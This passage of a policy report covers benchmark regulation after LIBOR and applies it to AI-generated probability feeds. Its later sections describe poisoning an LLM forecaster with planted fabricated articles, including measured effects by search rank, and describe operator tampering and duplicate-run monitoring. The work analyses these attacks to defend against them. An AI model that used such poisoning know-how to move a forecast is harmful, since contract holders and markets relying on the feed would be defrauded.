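| Group | Main requirements | Weakness of LIBOR that they address |
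|---|---|---|
| Governance (1–5) | One administrator responsible for the whole process, disclosure of conflicts of interest, staff pay that does not depend on the benchmark's level, internal oversight | The banks' own trade association ran the benchmark |
| Quality of the benchmark (6–10) | An active market behind the number, an order of priority for inputs, an explanation with each figure, periodic review | Submitters estimated rates at which banks rarely borrowed |
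| Quality of the methodology (11–15) | A published method, notice of changes, a plan for the benchmark's end, a code of conduct for submitters, controls over data collection | Traders could lobby submitters, and many contracts had no workable substitute for LIBOR |
| Accountability (16–19) | A complaints process, audits, five years of records, cooperation with regulators | Banks did not record how submitters reached a figure |

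The hardest question was how much a benchmark must depend on real trades. A rule that allowed only trades would have ended the reliance on estimates. But an administrator has to publish a number even on quiet days, when such a rule would leave it with nothing to publish or let one or two odd trades decide the result. A looser rule could have let banks keep guessing.

IOSCO settled this by setting different requirements for the market and the daily number. Under principle 7, on data sufficiency, the benchmark must measure an active market with genuine trades between independent buyers and sellers. On a given day, the administrator may still rely mostly or entirely on firm offers, or on estimates based on earlier trades. Gensler welcomed the requirement that benchmarks be "anchored by observable transactions", and IOSCO (2013) explained in the same announcement that each figure need not come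 "solely or even predominantly" from them.

Two other principles make the administrator's choices visible. Principle 8 requires guidelines on which inputs take priority and when the administrator may use its own judgment. Principle 9, which IOSCO added after the public consultation, requires a short explanation with each published figure, including how far it relied on judgment. Suppose an administrator uses trades first, then firm offers, then estimates. On a day with no trades or offers, it adds the 0.03-point rise in related futures prices to the previous day's rate of 4.90 percent and publishes 4.93 percent, with a note that the figure is an estimate. If that note appears every day for a month, users learn that trades and firm offers have stopped.

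One weakness of the compromise is that IOSCO did not define an active market and left that judgment to the administrator, which may lose income if it concludes that its own benchmark is no longer viable. The principles are also only recommendations, and in 2013 most IOSCO members did not regulate benchmark administrators.

IOSCO relied on disclosure, asking every administrator to publish a yearly statement of how far it complied with IOSCO's principles and to explain any departures. In *Implementation of the Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), IOSCO also promised to review progress within 18 months of publication, using information from users, regulators and the administrators themselves. Such a review can establish whether an administrator has an oversight committee and a complaints process. It is less able to show that a market is slowly disappearing, since an administrator can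 follow every procedure while the number of trades falls.

### The EU Benchmarks Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), usually called the Benchmarks Regulation, made many of these recommendations legally binding from January 2018. It covers published figures that determine payments on financial instruments and consumer loans, and figures that investment funds use to track returns, allocate assets or calculate performance fees.

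Several of its duties correspond closely to failures at the LIBOR banks. An administrator must keep its benchmark work separate from any business that creates a conflict of interest, and a manager must sign off each figure before publication. If a bank's trading or sales staff supply an input, the administrator must corroborate it with other data. It must report suspected manipulation to its regulator. It must also record every input, every use of judgment, and any data it left out and why, and keep these records for five years, or three for calls and messages.

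The regulation requires benchmarks to use transaction data "if available and appropriate", and otherwise allows verifiable estimates and quotes. This is close to IOSCO's compromise. It is weaker protection than it may seem, because dealers manipulated the 4 pm currency fix even though it already used prices from real trading.

The strictness of the rules depends on how much money refers to the benchmark. Article 20, *Critical benchmarks* (2016), sets the highest threshold.

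| Category | Test | Rules since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | At least €500 billion in contracts, instruments and funds, or other tests of importance | All the main duties, a yearly outside audit, and contributions that regulators can make compulsory |
| Significant | An average of at least €50 billion over six months, or a regulator's decision that the benchmark is hard to replace and its failure would do serious harm | The main duties |
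| Smaller | Neither test | Mostly exempt, with exceptions for climate benchmarks and some commodity benchmarks |

Banks may leave a benchmark panel because submitting rates brings legal risk and little reward. To prevent this, regulators can require a bank to contribute to a critical benchmark for up to five years. This power can keep a panel together, but it does not let regulators require banks to make the loans that their submissions are supposed to reflect.

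### Cutting back the rules

Until 2026, the EU Benchmarks Regulation also covered smaller benchmarks, although with lighter duties. Critics objected that administrators of harmless indices had to pay to comply with rules designed with LIBOR in mind. Lawmakers removed smaller benchmarks to reduce that burden, according to A&O Shearman's *EU provisional agreement on regulation amending the Benchmarks Regulation*. The amendment passed in May 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. An administrator can still opt in if EU use of its benchmark exceeds €20 billion, according to Ashurst's *EU reduces scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025). Some interbank rates remain under the full regime. FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* (2026) reports that the Danish regulator has been told that CIBOR, Denmark's equivalent of LIBOR, exceeds the €50 billion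 threshold.

Britain, which kept the EU rules after Brexit, may go further. HM Treasury's *Future regulatory regime for benchmarks and benchmark administrators* (2025) proposes to regulate only benchmarks and administrators that the Treasury designates on the FCA's advice. A benchmark would qualify if it had few practical substitutes and if its sudden end, or a loss of reliable data, would seriously harm markets or consumers. The Treasury would drop the value thresholds, which administrators had said were hard to apply because they could not easily calculate how much their benchmarks were used. Banks and asset managers could use unregulated benchmarks freely.

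The number of regulated administrators could fall from about 45 to between five and nine. In July 2026 the Treasury was still considering responses to the plan, according to KPMG (2026). In a joint response, the LMA (2026), a trade association for the loan market, and three other industry bodies broadly supported it but warned that parts were ambiguous and could cause abrupt changes for firms.

The Treasury accepts that the existing rules achieved many of their aims, including high standards and a smooth move away from LIBOR, but argues for changing them because regulating every benchmark costs more than the risks justify. That argument is persuasive for an index that nobody has much reason to manipulate, or that users can easily abandon.

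But the total value tied to a benchmark is an imperfect guide to the temptation to manipulate it. If €10 billion of loans refer to an interest rate, raising the rate by one basis point for a year transfers €1 million from borrowers to lenders. That sum could tempt somebody who holds a large share of the loans, especially if few trades determine the rate. In the EU, such a benchmark would fall well below both the €50 billion threshold and the opt-in level.

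Manipulating a smaller benchmark can still be illegal in the EU, because the ban is in a separate law on market abuse. But the administrator no longer has the same legal duty to keep the records that would prove the manipulation. Britain's market abuse rules base their definition of a benchmark on the regulation that the Treasury wants to repeal, and the Treasury has asked for advice on how to handle this.

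### From LIBOR to SOFR

Five years after Wheatley concluded that LIBOR could be repaired, the FCA and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee publicly doubted that it could survive. LIBOR now had a regulator, a new administrator and a code of conduct, but banks still made few of the loans it was supposed to measure. In July 2018 Randal Quarles, a vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said three-month dollar borrowing of this kind totaled about $500 million on a typical day, Mondaq reported. About $200 trillion of securities and contracts referred to dollar LIBOR across its various maturities.

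American firms and officials had already started looking for a replacement through the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of financial institutions working with the New York Fed. The ARRC (2021) later explained that in 2016 it had found no market for longer loans large enough to support a substitute, which left only overnight borrowing rates. In March 2018, when the committee published a report explaining its choice, the LSTA, a trade association for the US loan market, compared the average daily trading behind the candidates.

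| Rate | Daily transactions |
|---|---|
| Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) | more than $700 billion |
| Overnight Bank Funding Rate | $197 billion |
| Effective Federal Funds Rate | $79 billion |
| Three-month Treasury bills | $13 billion |
| Three-month dollar LIBOR | $0.5 billion |

The committee chose SOFR, which the New York Fed first published on April 3, 2018. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. In a typical deal, called a repo, a dealer sells Treasuries and agrees to buy them back the next day at a slightly higher price, and the difference is the interest. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* describes the calculation. The bank collects trades from three sources, excludes some in which lenders accept a low rate to obtain a particular security, and takes the volume-weighted median, so that half of the dollars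 are lent at or below the published rate and half at or above it.

By April 16, 2026, the day's trades came to $3,107 billion, according to MNI's *Secured Rates Stay Well-Behaved In Mid-Month* (2026). Suppose a dealer added $50 billion of borrowing at an inflated rate that day. The median would move only from the 50th percentile of the genuine dollars to about the 51st, and if many trades took place at the same rate, the published figure might not change at all. Paying a tenth of a percentage point too much on that sum would cost about

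$50 billion × 0.001 ÷ 360 ≈ $139,000

for one night. SOFR contracts commonly use an average of daily rates over the whole interest period, so the dealer would have to repeat this for three months, at a cost of about $12.5 million. A LIBOR trader needed only a message to a colleague on the right morning.

Volume and averaging provide most of the protection against manipulation. A rate based on a few trades at a single moment would also meet a requirement to use transaction data, but it would be much cheaper to manipulate.

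Firms were slow to switch from LIBOR. Dollar LIBOR exposures were $199 trillion at the end of 2016 and had grown to $223 trillion by the time of the ARRC's progress report in March 2021, despite repeated official warnings that the rate would end. Each firm had a reason to keep using the rate that its customers and trading partners used. The panel banks had agreed to keep submitting rates only until the end of 2021, a deadline regulators later extended to June 2023 for the main dollar rates. In November 2020, US regulators told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021.

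The FCA gives the timetable for the end of the 35 remaining rates:

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Bank panels for sterling, euro, Swiss franc and yen, and for one-week and two-month dollars |
| End of 2022 | Synthetic yen rates |
| March 2023 | Synthetic sterling rates for one and six months |
| June 30, 2023 | The remaining dollar panels |
| March 28, 2024 | Synthetic sterling rate for three months |
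| September 30, 2024 | Synthetic dollar rates for one, three and six months, the last LIBOR rates |

Synthetic LIBOR was a formula that kept old contracts working without bank submissions. For dollars, the administrator added a fixed amount to a forward-looking version of SOFR for the same length of loan, according to Baxter-Derrington in *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR to cease in September 2024*. The fixed amount compensated lenders for the usual gap between LIBOR and SOFR. With SOFR at 5.00 percent and a fixed amount of 0.26 percentage points, for example, synthetic LIBOR would have been 5.26 percent. Nobody could use synthetic LIBOR in new contracts.

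### What the switch cost

SOFR contains almost no bank credit risk, which LIBOR was meant to include. LIBOR rose when lenders worried that banks might fail, but the loans used to calculate SOFR are secured by Treasuries. A bank might lend a company $100 million at a rate linked to SOFR, then see its own borrowing costs rise by one percentage point more than SOFR in a crisis. The bank would lose $1 million a year that the company would have paid under a loan linked to LIBOR. The LSTA said in 2018 that SOFR was likely to be robust but was not yet a good reference rate for loans.

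Losing a benchmark that rises with banks' credit risk matters less if LIBOR measured that risk badly when lenders most needed it to, as the banks' low submissions during the financial crisis suggest. Such a benchmark is useful to lenders only if the banks report the rise.

Overnight secured borrowing rates can also jump sharply. On September 17, 2019, the overnight repo rate rose to 5.25 percent. *SOFR futures volumes surge as overnight repo rates spike* called the jump unprecedented. Averaging reduces the effect on contracts, since a one-day jump of three percentage points adds only about 0.03 points to a 90-day average.

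Some firms wanted new rates that included bank credit risk. In June 2021 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen warned that rates based on too few transactions could repeat LIBOR's shortcomings and be "vulnerable to manipulation and disruption", CFO Dive reported. British authorities repeated the warning in the FCA's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), issued the day after the last LIBOR rates were published. They also asked firms to limit their use of forward-looking versions of SOFR and its sterling equivalent, SONIA.

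The ARRC's closing report (2023) opens by saying that better governance could not make up for too few transactions. Wheatley's reforms could make submitters more careful, but he was wrong to expect that they would save LIBOR. He was right that replacing it quickly would be dangerous. An estimated $400 trillion of contracts had referred to LIBOR at some point before the switch, and the last LIBOR rate ended twelve years after his review. The New York Fed says that the American transition took billions of dollars, millions of hours of work and an act of Congress.

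Old contracts caused much of the difficulty because they were written on the assumption that LIBOR would always exist. NACT (2020), an association of corporate treasurers, described some that required the parties to ask banks for quotes if LIBOR disappeared and, if none replied, to use the last published value for the rest of the contract. This would have turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. Since 2021 the European Commission has had the power to name a replacement rate for such contracts when a major benchmark ends. Under IOSCO's principle 13, administrators should encourage users to name a workable substitute when they write the contract.

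## Applying benchmark rules to an AI probability feed

Lawmakers wrote the benchmark rules for interest rates, currency fixes and share indices, and the definitions have no category for a number that an AI system produces. Whether the rules cover an AI probability feed depends on the system's inputs and how people use its number.

### Is a probability an index?

Under the EU Benchmarks Regulation, a benchmark must first be an index. The *article 3 definitions* on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, define an index as a public figure that somebody regularly determines, by calculation or assessment, from "the value of one or more underlying assets or prices" or from "other values or surveys".

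A feed that updates every day meets most of this definition. The European Commission has separate rules on when a figure counts as public, and charging subscribers probably does not make it private. It is less clear whether the feed uses the right kind of inputs. A system that uses Polymarket or futures prices meets this requirement because it bases its number on prices. A system that uses only news articles meets it only if a news report contains "values" or if ten runs of a model count as a survey, and a court could decide either question either way.

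Leaving out market prices makes a feed harder to move by trading, but it could also take the feed outside the regulation. If an operator published one number that used market prices and one that did not, the regulation might cover only the first, which is easier to manipulate.

An index becomes a benchmark when it determines a payment under a financial instrument or financial contract, or when a fund measures its performance against the index. An instrument counts only if it trades on an exchange or similar venue, if someone has applied for it to trade there, or if a bank regularly deals in it with clients. A financial contract means only a consumer credit agreement or a home loan.

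| Use of the feed | Benchmark under EU law, if the feed is an index? |
|---|---|
| An exchange-listed note that pays according to the probability of a default | Yes |
| A fund that aims to track the feed | Yes |
| A mortgage whose interest rate depends on the feed | Yes |
| A private swap between two companies | Usually not |
| An insurance policy that pays if the probability of war passes 40 percent | No |
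| Risk software, alerts and news reports | No |

The regulation does not cover private contracts or software links, which are the most likely early uses of a feed. It also exempts a provider who could not reasonably have known that someone was using its index as a benchmark, according to the text on EUR-Lex (2021), the EU's law database.

Even if a feed counted as a benchmark, its administrator would have few duties until the feed passed the €50 billion threshold or a regulator designated it. If the administrator then ignores the rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) lets regulators publish a warning, after which banks and funds may not add new contracts that refer to the benchmark.

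Britain's rules are wider for now because they cover every benchmark produced in the country, whatever its size. HM Treasury noted that no other jurisdiction does this. But British firms may use unregistered foreign benchmarks until the end of 2030. If an exchange listed a contract that paid out on an AI feed, Mantic in London would probably need the regulator's approval to supply the number, while Vico in New York would not.

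That difference may soon disappear. On November 26, 2026, the Treasury confirmed it would regulate only the benchmarks and administrators it designates, according to RecoupIQ's *Treasury narrows 2018 benchmark rules, contracts need a check* (2026). Investment Week's *Nine in ten benchmark administrators set to fall outside of FCA's remit* (2026) reported that about nine in ten administrators will fall outside the new regime.

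The Treasury's consultation proposed letting the Treasury designate a company whose benchmarks matter only in combination. This would suit an AI operator that publishes thousands of small forecasts from one system, since one fault could distort them all. The consultation also opposed a voluntary opt-in. Without one, a British operator would be unable to ask for supervision to reassure its clients.

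### Manipulation offenses and the AI Act

The bans on manipulation apply to anyone who interferes with a benchmark, not just to administrators. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits supplying inputs to a benchmark that the person knew or should have known were false, and any other behavior that manipulates the calculation. It sets no minimum size. Someone who planted a fabricated article to move a feed behind a listed note would probably break this ban, even if they were not an appointed submitter. But the regulation defines a benchmark in nearly the same words as the Benchmarks Regulation, so it is also unclear here whether feeds based only on news count as benchmarks.

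The EU also bans false information that misleads investors about a share, so fabricating news about a listed company is illegal whether or not a feed uses it. The gap is for events with no traded price. If someone invented a scandal about a candidate to move an election forecast and collect on a private contract, neither ban would clearly apply, and the victim would have to rely on ordinary fraud law.

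Britain's criminal offense fits input poisoning less well. It covers false statements made to someone else in the course of setting a benchmark, and only for the kinds of benchmark that the Treasury specifies. An employee who entered a false number could commit the offense, but the author of a web page that the system found by itself might not.

The United States has no general licensing system for benchmark administrators. The CFTC brought its LIBOR and currency cases under laws against false reports and manipulation. It can use the same laws against someone who deceives traders in futures, swaps or event contracts (contracts that pay out according to whether something happens). Exchanges that the CFTC regulates may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, so an exchange would have to show that an AI feed was hard to manipulate before listing a contract based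 on it.

The CFTC can also block contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and a contract on the published probability of a war might qualify. No exchange makes these checks when two companies write a feed into a private agreement. The law on prediction markets is also unsettled, which affects feeds that use their prices. *Is alt data betting on prediction markets?* (Graham, 2026) describes these markets as full of legal uncertainties, though possibly one of the richest new data sources in years.

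The EU AI Act comes closest to describing the technical problem. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist data poisoning, meaning the corruption of training data, and inputs designed to make a model err. A fabricated article that the system retrieves would be such an input. But the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, policing and individual credit decisions, not forecasts of wars, rate decisions or company defaults. A bank's lending system might be on the list if the bank used the feed to score individual borrowers, and the bank would then have to assess how well the feed resists false news. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to secure them against intruders, which would help protect feeds from tampering at the model's supplier.

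### What the usual duties would require

An operator could follow the IOSCO principles without waiting for a law. They cover almost any benchmark other than official statistics, and IOSCO lets administrators apply them more lightly to new benchmarks so that the rules do not keep newcomers out. For example, an administrator that publishes too many figures to approve each one can check a random sample. The table applies eight of the main duties to an AI feed.

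| Duty | What it would require of an AI feed | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Separate forecasting from trading, disclose positions, and keep staff pay independent of the feed's level | Control over the model's supplier, whose staff could also hold linked contracts |
| Data sufficiency | A minimum of independent evidence, and no fixing without it | An active market in the thing the benchmark measures |
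| Input hierarchy | A published order, such as signed official data, prices from deep markets, licensed news, then the open web | IOSCO's own order, which starts with transactions |
| Methodology disclosure | The question's wording, model version, number of runs, aggregation rule and corrections | A formula that lets readers recompute the number |
| Change notice | Advance warning of a new model or prompt, with old and new results side by side | Notice of changes that the supplier makes without warning |
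| Submitter conduct | Controls over which sources the system uses and how it collects them | A code of conduct for the people who write the inputs |
| Audit trail | Five years of questions, prompts, documents, runs and overrides | An exact replay once the supplier has withdrawn the model |
| Fallback | A substitute that each contract names in advance | A close replacement, such as SOFR plus a fixed amount was for LIBOR |

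IOSCO's principle 14 clearly fits a feed least well. Under it, an administrator should accept submissions only from firms that follow its code of conduct. The people who write a feed's inputs may not know that the feed exists, and an attacker would sign any code without intending to follow it. Principle 15 fits better because it makes the administrator responsible for choosing outside sources and protecting the data it collects from them. Principle 2 adds written agreements with any outside company that helps produce the benchmark. For a feed, those companies are the model and search engine suppliers, and a small operator has little power to negotiate special terms with either.

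The data sufficiency rule is harder to adapt. No market in a country's chance of a coup is deep enough to support a benchmark. IOSCO makes an exception for indices that do not represent transactions, such as those that measure how much investors expect share prices to vary. But these indices take their data from a working options market, and IOSCO does not let small administrators relax the requirement for an active market. A feed based only on news therefore cannot fully comply, and its operator would have to declare the departure every year.

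A feed that relied on a Polymarket contract might comply more easily, because IOSCO accepts that a market with few trades can still be active. The principle would then favor a forecast based on a price that a few hundred dollars can move, rather than one based on a broad reading of the news. Instead of the market test, an administrator could require a minimum number of original reports from unrelated publishers, and publish no fixing when there are fewer. Lu and Zhang similarly recommended corroboration from sources of independent origin. The drawback would be that the feed published no probabilities for obscure companies, even though it might be the only forecast available for them.

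Explaining the number is also harder. A model can write the note that principle 9 requires with each figure, but the reasons it gives may not be what moved the forecast. The operator could instead remove each document in turn, rerun the forecast and publish how much the number changed. At about $2 a run, five runs for each of 22 documents would cost about $220 per forecast. This method would also miss small effects. If each five-run average varies by 2.7 points, the difference between two of them varies by 2.7 × √2, or 3.8 points, so a document that moved the forecast by three points could not be distinguished from chance variation.

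Publishing the method would help an attacker most by revealing the search queries. In Lu and Zhang's tests, planted articles raised forecasts by 0.26 on average when one ranked first in the search results, but by only 0.08 when the best-placed one ranked between seventh and twentieth. An attacker who knew the queries could aim for first place. But Lu and Zhang wrote their articles without seeing the queries, and the best-placed one still ranked between third and fourth on average. Publishing the aggregation rule and the number of runs would help an attacker less, since an attacker can guess that a feed uses a median or a mean.

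### Remedies and their costs

Accepting only signed documents from known publishers would stop the faked publisher names that defeated Lu and Zhang's list. But their forecaster was also badly wrong in some runs with no attack, when genuine news pointed the wrong way. Signed sources would probably be scarcest for small companies and local events. The operator would have to pay for licenses and accept that some real news would reach the feed late.

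The operator could delay disclosure to balance openness with secrecy. It would give an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, then publish the log three months later, the delay that Wheatley proposed for LIBOR submissions. Attackers would not see the queries while the contract was open, but a company that was the subject of a false story could not find it in the log and deny it before the fixing. Publishing the list of documents a few hours before the fixing, and the queries later, would give companies time to respond. But it would also show attackers which websites the system trusts, and those probably change little from month to month.

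To help detect tampering by the operator, a second organization could run the same system on the same documents and withhold any number that differed from its own by more than, say, eight points. Two honest averages of five runs each would differ by that much about 4 percent of the time, so a feed with 500 questions would have about 18 false alarms a day. An insider who added four points would go undetected about 85 percent of the time. Publishing the average of the two results would work better, because it would halve the insider's distortion every time and reduce random variation.

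Five extra runs per question would cost $10 a day. For 500 questions, that is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Checking only the questions with linked contracts would cost far less. The operator would also have to show its proprietary system to an outsider. The check would not expose a fabricated article, since both organizations would read it.

Limits on the operator's trading would remove its most direct motive to distort the number. The simplest rule would ban the company and its staff from holding contracts linked to the feed or to the events it forecasts. A ban would also remove the incentive for accuracy that comes from betting on one's own forecasts, and some companies may depend on trading income. A lighter rule would allow trading only after publication and require a daily record of positions. IOSCO asks firms that submit inputs to keep records of their traders' exposures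 for five years. For a feed, the daily record would let an auditor check whether errors favored the operator. Neither rule would cover a friend or client who trades on the operator's behalf.

An administrator could also cap the contracts linked to one feed. IOSCO's design factors include the size of the underlying market compared with trading in contracts that refer to the benchmark. Suppose one fabricated article can shift a forecast by 0.20, and the author faces a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the attack stops paying if no holder has more than

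$100,000 ÷ 0.20 = $500,000

of exposure. A shipping company with that much exposure would receive only $150,000 if the probability of war rose from 0.10 to 0.40, which would hardly cover a damaged ship. Honest users would therefore outgrow the cap quickly. An operator could enforce it through the licenses it sells, but two parties can copy a published number into a private contract without asking, and one trader can hold contracts through several companies.

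Fallback rules set what a contract pays if the feed stops or the administrator suspends a fixing. Old LIBOR contracts commonly fell back on the last published value, but this works badly for a probability, which can move close to 0 or 1 as the event's date approaches. Another company's feed is a better fallback, unless both feeds run on the same model and it has just been withdrawn. Administrators of critical benchmarks in Britain must hold enough money to run for six months, and firms told the FCA that they could manage the end of a benchmark with 12 months' notice. A start-up that rents its model may be unable to promise that much money or notice.

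A contract can also use the event's outcome as its fallback. A contract for $1 million times the probability of a default would then pay $1 million if the company defaulted and nothing if it did not. If the unmanipulated forecast was 0.40, the average payout stays at $400,000, but the parties must wait for the outcome and accept an all-or-nothing payout.

Settling on the event itself also removes a reason to plant fake evidence. Suppose genuine news has raised the forecast from 0.25 to 0.40, and the contract reverts to the previous week's value whenever the administrator finds fabricated evidence. The party that owes the payment could publish a clumsy fake, wait for someone to expose it, and save $150,000. If the contract settled on the event instead, the fake would leave the average payout unchanged.

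### Regulating now or later

The first argument for waiting is that little depends on AI feeds today. Several companies compete, so a bank that distrusts one can consult another. Requiring operators to pay for signed archives, re-runs and outside audits would burden the smallest most and could leave the market to one or two large ones, which would make each remaining feed a more valuable target. Nobody yet knows which rules would work. The strongest defense against fabricated news changed 29 percent of forecasts on days without an attack, and a law requiring it might have kept a poor design in use.

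Regulators are moving the same way for ordinary benchmarks. Trade associations including ISDA, which represents derivatives dealers and users, back the narrower British regime and have asked the Treasury not to designate too many benchmarks. But CMCE (2026), which speaks for commodity firms, warned that the Treasury's plan risks undermining internationally recognized standards by using only qualitative tests for designation and dropping the separate rules for commodity benchmarks.

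LIBOR looked manageable until too many contracts depended on it, and replacing it then took years. The EU and British tests for designating a smaller benchmark could lead regulators to act just as late on an AI probability feed, because both tests depend partly on whether the benchmark has few substitutes. A benchmark usually meets that condition only once it has become hard to replace.

LIBOR was hard to leave because firms wanted the rate their trading partners used, partly so that a LIBOR swap could hedge a LIBOR loan, and because many contracts ran for decades. The comparison is weaker for a one-year insurance policy that refers to a war forecast. The policy is not tied to other contracts in this way, and when it expires the parties can choose another feed, so competition between feeds gives real protection. Competition protects less if dealers begin hedging one feed-linked contract with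 another, or if the competing feeds all rely on the same model. Regulators could watch for long contracts and a market in hedges, both of which would appear well before use reaches €50 billion.

Storing logs, recording staff positions and telling clients to name a fallback would cost an operator little, so these duties can apply before large sums depend on the feed, while audits and re-runs can wait. An exchange, insurer or bank could require the first three duties in its contract with the operator, without any new law. Buyers may have little reason to insist, however, since the Treasury plans to drop the requirement that British banks and funds use only approved benchmarks. The logs are the most urgent, because an operator can disclose its trading or add a fallback later, but nobody can reconstruct the documents and model runs behind an old number if the operator didn't save them.
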